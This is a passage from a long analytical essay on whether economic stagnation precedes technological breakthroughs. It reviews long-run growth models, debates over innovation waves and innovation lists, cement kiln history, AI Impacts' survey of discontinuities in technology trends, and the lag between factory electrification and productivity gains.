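As Y grows without limit, Y^(−b) shrinks to zero, which it reaches at the finite time t = 1/(abY₀^b). The present growth rate g is aY₀^b, so the time left is 1/(bg). With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, much like the shrinking waits in the simplest model of combining inventions.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation of this kind to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, adding random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. He estimated b at about 0.55 and found that output would most likely become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't expect this to happen literally. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse, and he takes this as a sign that the economy is unstable in both directions.

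Recent growth has fallen far behind the model. World output grew by about 3.6 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, with b = 0.55, the formula for the time left gives about 50 years. Without random shocks, growth would have had to be about 6.5 percent in 2019 for output to reach infinity in 2047.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was part of the smooth acceleration. He fitted the model only to data up to a given date, simulated many possible futures and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been near the low end of the simulated range.

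### Objections to the long-run trend

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the data before 1500 cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, the historical record shows no general tendency to accelerate that would suggest another growth explosion.

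The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that poor data should weaken confidence in both accounts. He conceded that a 50 percent error in the population estimate for AD 1 would change the apparent trend, and that the real error could easily be larger. But he thinks continuous acceleration is simpler than a series of steady modes and better matches growth since 1500, for which there are better data. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman added that much of the criticism targets Kremer's b = 1, although any value above zero leads to infinity. He also allowed that growth may have come in separate episodes, all of which could be in the past.

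Even if growth did accelerate smoothly for millennia, the trend no longer holds. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calculates that output would have become infinite in the late twentieth century if growth had followed such an accelerating curve from starting points between 1300 and 1950.

The trend ended because people stopped having larger families as their incomes rose. Galor's theory includes this change, while Kremer's basic equation leaves it out. After the change, a richer world no longer automatically produces more inventors, and growth need not speed up as population rises.

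Davidson argues that sufficiently advanced AI could restore the link, since an economy could then use its output to build more researchers. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that such models depend on a "knife edge": growth eventually steadies if each addition to the stock of machines and AI yields slightly less than the one before, but output heads towards infinity if each yields slightly more. Growth figures from before 1500 are too rough to show which applies, and they describe an economy in which people did the research.

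## Whether major innovations cluster after economic stagnation

The dates of major innovations are a more direct test of whether stagnation causes transitions than long-run growth figures are. Researchers have dated the first commercial use of many inventions since about 1760. If stagnation does cause transitions, these dates should fall in or just after slumps more often than at other times.

### Schumpeter's waves

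In *Business Cycles* (1939), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that industrial economies grow in waves of about 50 years. A radical innovation such as the railway opens a new industry, and its first firms earn high profits. Imitators then enter the industry, creating a boom. Once they saturate the market, profits shrink and growth slows until other innovations start a new wave. *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) lists Schumpeter's first two waves as 1787 to 1842 and 1843 to 1897, and says the third began in 1898 and turned down in 1925.

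Simon Kuznets reviewed Schumpeter's book in 1940 and objected that Schumpeter had not shown that the waves existed in output as well as in prices, shown that radical innovations came in bunches, or explained why they would. Kleinknecht, who defends the waves, concedes that Kuznets was essentially right on all three points. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, adds that Schumpeter never claimed that unrelated radical innovations bunch together. A single innovation could start a wave if it was radical enough.

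Testing the claim requires knowing when the economy stagnated. Prices have moved in long waves since 1790, but the evidence for long waves in output is much weaker. Nikolai Kondratieff, the Russian economist who made the idea famous in the 1920s, found them in only 11 of his 21 production and consumption series. In J. J. van Duijn's 1983 figures, British industry grew by 1.7 percent a year between the 1870s and the 1890s, down from 3.0 percent in the decades before. American industry slowed too, but only from 6.2 to 4.7 percent, so American firms that launched new products in the 1880s were not in a stagnant economy.

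### Mensch's depression trigger

Gerhard Mensch argued in *Stalemate in Technology* (1975) that basic innovations cluster in depressions. In his account, as an industry's market fills up, its firms run out of worthwhile improvements and resort to "pseudo-innovations" to keep sales going. Profits fall, and investors who ignored risky inventions while the old products paid well now have less to lose by backing them. Imitators then build the resulting innovations into the industries of the next boom.

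To test this, Mensch listed basic innovations and dated each by the year when a firm first put it into production or sold it. He took 41 of them from the 61 inventions listed in a 1958 book by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Counting by decade from 1740 to 1960, he found clusters before 1787 and in 1815–27, 1871–85 and 1926–38, with few innovations in the long periods between. The inventions themselves were spread more randomly over time, and the delay between invention and first use seemed to shorten in depressions. Both findings suggest that slumps changed the behaviour of investors rather than inventors.

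However, the timing fits the theory poorly. Mensch placed the stalemates around 1825, 1873 and 1929, so each of the last three swarms began before the crisis that supposedly triggered it, in one case by ten years. Some industries may have run out of profitable improvements before the wider economy slumped, but showing this would require data on their profits.

### Disputes over the list

John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete re-examined Mensch's list in 1981. They objected that Jewkes and his co-authors had studied inventions and never meant their examples as a representative sample. They also dated the same innovations again, which required settling disagreements within their own team, and often arrived at different years. With the new dates, the delay between invention and use no longer shrank in depressions. Some innovations did cluster in the 1930s, but most fell in the recovery.

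Edwin Mansfield gave an example of how much the dating matters. Mensch dated the diesel locomotive to 1934, during the Depression, but Mansfield preferred 1913. Mansfield also pointed out that Mensch's list included the zip fastener but left out the computer and the contraceptive pill. Both reached the market after the Second World War, so leaving them out makes the 1930s stand out more.

Van Duijn compiled a longer list of 80 innovations behind thirteen growth industries. His counts for the middle of the twentieth century were:

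| Phase | Years | Innovations | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 1921–29 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Depression | 1930–37 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Recovery | 1938–48 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Prosperity | 1949–57 | 9 | 1.0 |

He concluded that major new products are most likely to appear during a recovery. But the period he counted as recovery was three years longer than the one he counted as depression, and the number of major new products per year was almost the same in both. The depression rate was more than double that of the 1920s, as Mensch would expect, but with so few products, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 7 percent of the time.

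### Two broad waves

In 1986 Solomos Solomou tested the innovation lists compiled by Mensch and van Duijn, and an earlier one by Kleinknecht. He compared the average number of innovations per year in different periods and concluded that the data were compatible with random shocks.

Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had applied Mensch's narrow dates to van Duijn's list, which shows a much broader wave. To reduce the bias of any one compiler, he pooled 311 cases from three lists. An innovation on all three lists counted three times because it was the most likely to be important. He then shifted the turning points in economic growth 12 years earlier, to allow for the time an innovation needs to affect the economy, and compared the periods between them using a t-test, which measures whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the scatter around them.

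Innovation rates were significantly higher in 1881–1901 and 1927–62 than in the periods before and after. On one of the three lists, the average rose from 0.9 innovations a year in 1861–81 to 1.8 in 1881–1901, fell to 0.8, and rose again to 1.4 in 1927–62. Kleinknecht also checked a separate collection of about a thousand "breakthrough" patents, mainly British. Patents for new products showed the same waves, though slightly weaker, while those for new production processes followed a different pattern.

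These results count against Mensch's version of the theory. The number of innovations only rises before the mid-nineteenth century, so the data don't show his first two swarms. By Kleinknecht's dating of economic growth, 23 of the 35 years in the second broad wave of innovation fell in the boom that began in 1939. Kleinknecht still thinks prolonged depression triggers such waves. Slow growth could have started both waves, but he accepts that no statistical test on so few can prove a regular cycle.

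### Uneven counts without a cycle

Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht and Solomou both used tests designed for data that follow a bell curve, which counts of rare events usually do not. If innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one a year, 37 percent of years have none, 37 percent have one, 18 percent have two and 8 percent have three or more.

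Chance alone then makes some decades look much more inventive than others. The average decade has ten innovations, but about two decades in five have either seven or fewer, or thirteen or more. A researcher who draws the boundaries after seeing the data can place them around the high and low stretches, and will then find a "significant" difference. Silverberg thinks that dividing the record by economic waves and adding a time lag can have the same effect, although Kleinknecht got similar results with leads of 10 and 15 years. (Structural-break tests try to correct for such a search over dates.)

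In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. Statisticians call a larger variance overdispersion. Here are two invented decades with ten innovations each:

| | Innovations in each year | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade A | 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decade B | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.2 |

Decade B is overdispersed, but its variance stays at 3.2 however its years are shuffled. The two busy years could be side by side or far apart, in a slump or in a boom. Overdispersion therefore shows that innovations are more bunched than independent arrivals would be, but not that the bunches come at regular intervals or after stagnation.

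A process with no memory can produce the same effect. Suppose a coin toss each year sets the expected number of innovations at either 0.2 or 1.8. The mean is still 1, but the variance rises to 1.64 (the mean plus 0.64, the variance of the rate). Some years have many more innovations than others, but nothing about one year helps predict the next.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged earlier lists of innovations, counted each innovation once at its earliest date, and used Poisson regression to estimate how the average rate of innovation changed over time. They tested several definitions of clustering, and the data supported only the weakest, overdispersion, which means that the counts varied more than a Poisson model predicts. They found no regular cycle and no sign that one busy spell makes another more likely, and concluded that long-wave authors had claimed more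 than the evidence supported.

A later paper, *When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005), explains why economists kept finding cycles of 50 to 60 years. In many economic series, slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones and no particular length stands out. The biggest apparent cycle then tends to be half as long as the period the data cover, and twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of data.

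de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, did find cycles in Silverberg and Verspagen's series, which runs from 1764 to 1976 and never exceeds eight innovations a year. They fitted a rising trend plus a wave, tried every wavelength from 1 to 66 years, and kept the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in the combined model. The other three were, but the search makes this less impressive, since about three of 66 wavelengths would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. Their model also makes no allowance for overdispersion, which makes chance patterns look more significant than they are.

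Even if the cycles are real, innovation peaks don't consistently follow stagnation. De Groot and Franses date an innovation peak to 1934–36, close to the economic low of 1940, but they date an innovation low to 1851–53, soon after the slump of 1848. They call this a reversal and say the data cannot show which pattern will hold in future.

Long swings in the economy don't require depressions to trigger innovation either. In Silverberg and Lehnert's model, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate, and firms adopt them by investing in new equipment, yet output still fluctuates irregularly over 40 to 60 years. A burst of innovation in the model raises productivity growth only 20 to 30 years later, so some bursts will fall in slumps by coincidence.

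### Breakthrough patents

All these lists depend on somebody's judgement of what counts as a major innovation. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, instead used the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones:

1. They weighted each term in a patent, giving a high weight to terms that the patent used often and few earlier patents had used.
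2. They compared the weighted terms of two patents to get a similarity score, from 0 for no shared terms to 1 for the same terms in the same proportions.
3. They added up a patent's scores with all patents from the following ten years and divided the total by the same sum for the previous five years.
4. They adjusted for differences between years and called the top 10 percent of patents breakthroughs.

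Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor, for example, was very unlike earlier patents, but many later ones used its language. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system also resembled later patents, but it resembled earlier ones too, so its ratio of later to earlier similarity is lower.

The method ranks about 250 historically important patents at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th when they are ranked by citations from other patents. But it puts pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth, and its ten-year window can miss inventions that took longer to catch on.

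Kelly and colleagues find three waves of breakthroughs per person. Electricity and transport drove the first, chemicals and electricity the second, and computing and communications the third. They date the first wave to 1870–80 in their text but to the 1880s in their summary.

| | Late 19th century | Between the wars | Late 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow economic growth (Kleinknecht) | 1873–93 | 1913–39 | from 1974 |
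| Innovation swarms (Mensch) | 1871–85 | 1926–38 | |
| Strong innovation (Kleinknecht) | 1881–1901 | 1927–62 | |
| Innovation peaks (de Groot and Franses) | 1883–86 | 1934–36 | |
| Breakthrough patents (Kelly and colleagues) | 1870–80 | 1920–35 | from 1985 |

Only the most recent patent wave clearly followed a lull. It began about ten years after growth slowed, and Kleinknecht predicted in 1987 that radical innovations would surge in the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because total patenting per head also rose sharply after 1980. Kelly and colleagues also warn that a rush to patent in one field, such as software, can make its patents look influential. The nineteenth-century wave followed the 1873 slowdown if it is dated to the 1880s, but not if it began in 1870. The interwar wave falls within a long period of slow growth that includes the First World War, but it started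 about ten years before the Depression, in a decade when US industry grew by 4.8 percent a year. O'Reilly notes in *Dating Major Global Financial Crises* that the crises of the 1930s and 2000s came soon after peaks in the patent index, which is the reverse of the order Mensch proposed.

Patent data are not a direct test of Mensch's claim. He argued that slumps push investors to use existing inventions, and a patent usually comes before the first sale, so a wave of patents in good times is compatible with his theory. Kelly and colleagues find better evidence for the reverse effect, of innovation on growth, since productivity grew faster in the ten years after a rise in their index.

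The slowdown in US productivity growth since 2003 is little reason to expect a burst of innovation. The idea that stagnation causes transitions fits the 1930s and the 1980s but not the 1840s or the 1920s, and the broad wave of innovation in the mid-twentieth century continued through a long boom.

### Perez's technological revolutions

Carlota Perez, a researcher on technology and economic development, studies groups of related technologies rather than the dates of single innovations. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she counts five technological revolutions: the Industrial Revolution from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and electricity from the 1870s, oil and mass production from the 1910s, and computing from the 1970s. She defines a revolution as a cluster of connected innovations, generally with new products, new infrastructure and a cheap input such as a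 new source of energy.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger explains that, in Perez's account, each revolution has two periods of 20 to 30 years. During installation, entrepreneurs experiment, investors speculate, and a financial bubble grows and bursts. During deployment, institutions adapt, and successful business models spread through the rest of the economy.

Perez and Murray Leach (2022) argue in *Technological Revolutions* that a revolution comes whenever the economy "confronts maturity", which sounds like Mensch's saturated industries. But by Perez's dates, revolutions don't follow slumps. She dates the mass-production revolution from Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, and the Depression came midway through it. She dates the computing revolution from the microprocessor in 1971, at the end of the post-war boom and before the stagnation of the 1970s.

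The theory is hard to test. Perez and Murray Leach say that such divisions of history can't be judged correct or incorrect because they are theoretical frameworks. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Francisco Louçã recounts that he and Freeman, who had earlier criticised Mensch's list, argued that figures for total output hide the most important changes, which are in the structure of the economy. If so, neither a boom nor a slump in those figures would count against the theory.

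The theory's timing is also flexible. If installation lasts at most 30 years, deployment of computing should have begun by about 2000. Whenever Wladawsky-Berger asked Perez about this, she replied that deployment had not begun, because the crashes of the early and late 2000s had not corrected the financial system enough. In 2024 she wrote that computing had brought the world to the threshold of a golden age, but that reaching it depended on government policy. A forecaster could not have used the theory to predict when the delay would start or end.

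Perez places AI within the computing revolution because it depends on microprocessors and the internet. Electricity similarly depended on cheap steel. She compares AI to plastics, which spread to every industry midway through the age of mass production without starting a new revolution. She thinks no single technology, however powerful, can drive a revolution's long surge of development, and suggests that the next one could combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. This resembles the convergence that some forecasters expect.

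Others think a new revolution has already begun. Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum popularised the idea of a "fourth industrial revolution" that joins digital systems to physical machines, and some versions give AI and robotics the main role. AI's dependence on computing is a weak argument against this view, because the revolutions on Perez's list also built on earlier technologies. Cheap steel appeared in the 1860s, during the railway age, and became central to the next revolution. Computers were in use in the 1950s and 1960s, before the microprocessor, which she treats as the start of another revolution.

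Perez allows that AI could be a forerunner in the same way, so the disagreement is partly about when a forerunner becomes a revolution. Under her definition, that depends on whether AI acquires its own cheap input, infrastructure and group of new industries, or mainly spreads through those that computing has already created.

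## Cement, glass and minicomputers

Lists of major innovations combine many industries, so a quiet decade in one can hide a busy decade in another. The management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson instead studied industries individually, beginning in 1986 with airlines, cement and minicomputers, the smaller, cheaper machines that competed with mainframes from the 1960s.

AcaWiki's page on *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* notes that the paper's account of change resembles punctuated equilibrium. The biologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the idea in 1972 to explain why many fossil species change little for millions of years, while new species appear within a geologically short time.

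### The technology cycle

Anderson and Tushman (1990) describe how industries move from a breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, to a dominant design. An "era of ferment" follows the discontinuity, in which the new technology competes with the old one and rival versions of the new technology compete with each other. Once one version becomes the standard, an "era of incremental change" lasts until the next discontinuity.

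They tested the cycle on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. For each industry they tracked a main measure of performance, such as the daily output of the largest cement kiln, and recorded a discontinuity when an innovation greatly improved it. They counted a design as dominant if it held more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

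Where patents were not a major factor, a single standard generally followed each discontinuity. The breakthrough version never became the standard, and the version that did always performed below the best available at the time. Sales peaked only after a standard had emerged. Most of the measured technical progress came in the eras of ferment.

The length of the ferment depended on whether the discontinuity made existing firms' skills obsolete or more useful. Anderson and Tushman had predicted that ferment would last longer when skills became obsolete, and that newcomers would set the standard in those cases.

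### A century of cement kilns

Cement makers burn limestone and clay in a kiln and grind the result to powder. In 1890 nearly all of them used upright kilns. The rotary kiln, a long, slowly turning tube, was patented in England in 1877, but English engineers could not make it profitable. Prentice (2008), in *The origins of American industrial success*, explains that American firms succeeded because new oil fields in Ohio and California produced oil too impure for lamps and therefore very cheap. A jet of burning oil made the kiln's temperature easy to control, so even primitive early versions worked fairly well. In the late 1890s the Atlas company adapted the kiln to powdered coal, which was cheaper still, and rotary kilns spread across the country and back to Europe. The price of cement fell by more than half between 1890 and 1913, mostly before 1902.

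The standard rotary kiln in 1900 was 60 feet long. Cement Kilns' *Wet and semi-wet process kilns* recounts that Thomas Edison was widely derided for planning 150-foot kilns, but they were running by 1905 and proved easier and cheaper to operate. The next major change was the suspension preheater, which uses the kiln's hot exhaust gas to warm the powdered raw material before it enters the kiln. Engelhart (1955), in *Suspension Preheating of Dry Pulverized Materials*, reported on the first one fitted to an American kiln.

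| Kiln | Barrels a day | Fuel per barrel (million Btu) |
|---|---|---|
| 60-foot rotary, around 1900 | about 200 | about 1.3 |
| 150-foot rotary, early results | perhaps 300 | |
| American kiln before preheater, early 1950s | 860 | 1.1 |
| The same kiln with preheater | 1,500 | 0.65–0.70 |

*The figures for the two early kilns come from a textbook chapter, *Preparation And Mixing Of The Raw Materials Part 3*, which gives the fuel as 100 pounds of coal; the conversion assumes 13,000 Btu a pound.*

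These figures come from individual kilns rather than yearly records, so they can't show how much progress came in each era. They suggest that fuel use per barrel was fairly stable for half a century while kilns grew larger. The preheater then cut fuel use per barrel by about 40 percent.

### Why the quiet period lasted so long

The preheater ended the stable period in Europe in the 1950s, but not in the United States. German engineers had one in commercial use by 1951. By 1974 two-thirds of German kilns had preheaters, compared with 7 percent of American ones. Most American kilns still used the older wet process, which feeds the kiln a watery slurry and burns extra fuel to dry it.

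Uusitalo and Grønhaug, in *The Emergence and Consequences of Path Dependence in the U.S. Cement Industry*, trace the delay to several causes. Fuel made up about a quarter of an American producer's costs, against half to three-quarters in Europe, so saving it mattered less. Demand from the new interstate highways kept profits high whatever process a firm used. Sticky alkali compounds also built up in the preheater and choked it. Alkali left in the cement could damage concrete, and American public projects limited how much the cement could contain. Fuller, the American licensee, sold about a dozen more systems between 1955 and 1958, but the design had largely fallen out of use in the United States by the mid-1960s.

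Uusitalo and Grønhaug credit the 1973 oil crisis and foreign competitors with ending the deadlock, but by their own dates, engineering seems to have begun ending it earlier. American plants started installing preheaters again in 1972, with a bypass that diverted some of the exhaust gas and kept the alkalis from building up. The price of oil more than doubled between 1973 and 1974, which greatly strengthened the case for switching. Only 2 of the 42 kilns that started up between 1976 and 1982 used the wet process. More than half were precalciner kilns, which burn part of the fuel in the preheater. Nearly all new installations are now of this type, according to Cement Kilns' *Precalciner kilns*.

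Local conditions also affected how quickly precalciners spread. In *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017) studied American plants from 1953 to 2013 and found that firms were more likely to adopt the technology when it would save them a lot on fuel, and less likely when they had many competitors nearby. A firm with many local rivals may sell too little cement to recover the cost of a new kiln.

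An American forecaster in 1960 would have learned little about the next transition from the half-century since Edison's long kilns. The replacement already working in Germany and the price of fuel were better evidence.

### What the cycle can predict

A settled design explains why technology changes only incrementally during a stable period. Once most firms have bought the same kind of kiln, trained their workers on it and found suppliers for it, making small improvements costs much less than switching to a new design. This doesn't explain when the period will end. A set of reading notes, *P. Anderson and M. Tushman*, lists nine hypotheses from the 1990 study, and none concerns the length of the era of incremental change. Two concern the length of the ferment that follows a breakthrough, so they are useful only after a transition has started.

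The quiet periods also varied too much to suggest a typical length. In cement, more than sixty years passed between Edison's long kilns and the American return to preheaters. The minicomputer record covers only 24 years, yet in that time the industry moved from separate transistors to integrated circuits and from magnetic to semiconductor memory.

Even the idea that a settled design eventually reaches its limits has misled forecasters. Murmann and Frenken's 2006 review, *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, covers a 1995 study by Rebecca Henderson of machines that used light to print circuits onto microchips. Engineers expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light as it reached its limits, but those limits kept moving because lenses and other components improved unexpectedly and users' needs changed.

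Murmann and Frenken also found that researchers disagreed about what counts as a dominant design and whether it causes an industry to stabilize or results from that stability. Some looked for a dominant design in a whole product, others in a single component. Some products had a dominant design only briefly. One study found one in aircraft from 1933 to 1942, after which designs became more varied as aircraft took on more uses. A researcher who can choose the component and the period has a good chance of finding a cycle.

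Coding the eras in hindsight may also exaggerate how productive ferment is. Suppose a machine's performance rises by 2 units a year for 19 years and by 40 units in one exceptional year. A historian calls that year a discontinuity and the five years beginning with it an era of ferment. That era then contains 48 of the 78 units gained, or 62 percent, although four of the five years were ordinary. Anderson and Tushman predicted that most improvement would come outside the era of incremental change, and the breakthrough falls outside it by definition. Their finding therefore supports the claim that progress is uneven more strongly than the claim that competition between designs speeds it up.

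Whether a transition looks sudden also depends on the region studied. In American data, the preheater looks like a sudden change in the 1970s after decades of stability, but worldwide it spread steadily, from a first commercial kiln in 1951 to 285 kilns outside the United States by 1966 and more than 500 worldwide by 1971.

### Jumps in 38 technology trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) avoids some of these problems by using a numerical rule. It is also a much broader search, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

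AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump by how many years it put a technology ahead of its earlier rate of progress. A technology that stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year would take 100 years to reach 800 at that rate. If the next record, five years later, is 800, the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and judged whether each was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend.

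| | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| Separate events behind the large, robust jumps | 10 |

*Jumps found by AI Impacts.*

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are probably too high for technology in general. Even so, a trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years on average, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. These jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend. Anderson and Tushman's figure is much higher partly because they counted whole eras and didn't require a breakthrough to equal a century of earlier progress.

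The survey gives little support to the idea that stagnation leads to jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events but leaves open how the chance of a jump depends on the earlier speed of progress. She reports that two followed very slow progress. The tallest structures had grown from 5 to 13 metres in seven thousand years before Egypt's Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight in a thousand years before nuclear weapons made them thousands of times more powerful. At least six of the other eight followed continuing improvement. For example, ships were getting larger at an accelerating rate before the giant *Great Eastern* of 1858, and the temperature at which materials could superconduct had been rising gradually before it jumped in 1987.

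The method also counts the same gain as a larger jump when it follows slow progress. A gain of 200 units is a 100-year jump if earlier progress was 2 units a year, but only a 10-year jump if it was 20. Large jumps would therefore appear more often after slow progress even if absolute gains were equally likely at any time. A fair test would also need to include the slow periods that ended without a jump.

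Jumps seem to be linked to lasting changes in growth rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The link also has clear exceptions, such as the tallest pyramid, which no other structure exceeded in height for nearly four thousand years.

### Steady progress in a new use

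Some of these jumps came from technologies that had been improving steadily in other uses. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then two British airmen flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years.

Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach roughly 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that crossing the ocean at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first flight across the Atlantic added sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed to the record at once.

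The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal offer a general explanation for such cases that also borrows from biology. New species often form when a small population moves into a new environment. Similarly, they argue, a technology can change very little when it moves to a new use, but its new users want different things from it and may have much more money to spend. Development then speeds up, and the technology sometimes returns to compete in its original market. Levinthal's main example is radio. Heinrich Hertz built equipment in the 1880s to study electromagnetic waves in a laboratory, and Guglielmo Marconi used much the same technology to send telegraph messages. Range mattered much more for telegraphy than it had in the laboratory, and later uses required transmitters that could carry a voice.

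The rotary kiln partly fits this pattern. It failed in England but succeeded in a place with cheap oil, although it was still used for the same purpose. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern poorly, because they relied on a newly discovered physical process and an enormous research programme.

Where the explanation holds, forecasters can learn more by watching the challenger in its existing use than by timing the quiet period in the market it might enter. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile made weapons delivery across the Atlantic far faster, a jump that Grace thinks was plausibly predictable in this way. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, many times faster than the aircraft of the time. Anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast a large jump once rockets had the range, even though the record for crossing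 the Atlantic showed no sign of it.

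## Electric motors in factories and the delay before productivity rises

American manufacturers installed electric motors for more than thirty years before their productivity growth picked up. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which responded to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that people in 1900 could have been just as disappointed with electricity. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting by then, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power.

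Thomas Edison began selling power from central stations in 1882, and factories probably began using electric motors a year later. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives figures for the period that followed.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Annual growth over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
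|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 2.4% | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 1.3% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% | 75 |

*US manufacturing. The growth rates are calculated from Devine's figures.*

Growth in output per hour slowed in every decade up to 1919, while electricity went from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. After 1919, that growth rate rose fivefold. Electricity's share of factory power grew by about 2.5 percentage points a year both before and after 1919, so the increase must have come from how factories used motors rather than how many they had.

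### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

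At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a single motor. In 1895 a motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Other factories divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that one department could run while another stood idle. This "group drive" remained common through the First World War, and engineers were still defending it in 1926. It was eventually replaced by "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

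Electric motors benefited factories more by raising output than by saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs. Unit drive allowed managers to arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output had risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, but even a quarter of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

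Most manufacturers still waited. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity was also expensive until large regional utilities took over from small local ones, and its real price didn't fall substantially until about 1914–17. In the 1920s, with cheap power and good conditions for investment, firms built new plants designed around unit drive. Many had a single storey and lighter walls, which no longer needed to support the shafts.

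### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright measure the result by total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Such a broad change suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions. Electricity is a good candidate because output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

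Changes in the labor market also contributed to the productivity surge across industries. More than a million European immigrants had arrived each year in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws ended mass immigration. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think the surge was so large because this change coincided with the new factories, so the gains of the 1920s were larger than electricity alone could have produced.

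The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, 14 percent in farming and 22 percent (about 2 percent a year) in the private economy as a whole. National output per head stayed close to its long-run trend, as Jones found for every general-purpose technology of the past 150 years. Electrification therefore brought a transition in factory productivity but not in national income growth.

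In 1910, stable productivity figures would have been poor evidence against a coming surge. A forecaster would have learned more from the spread of unit drive and the price of power. But electrification is a famous success, so it may not be typical.

### The productivity J-curve

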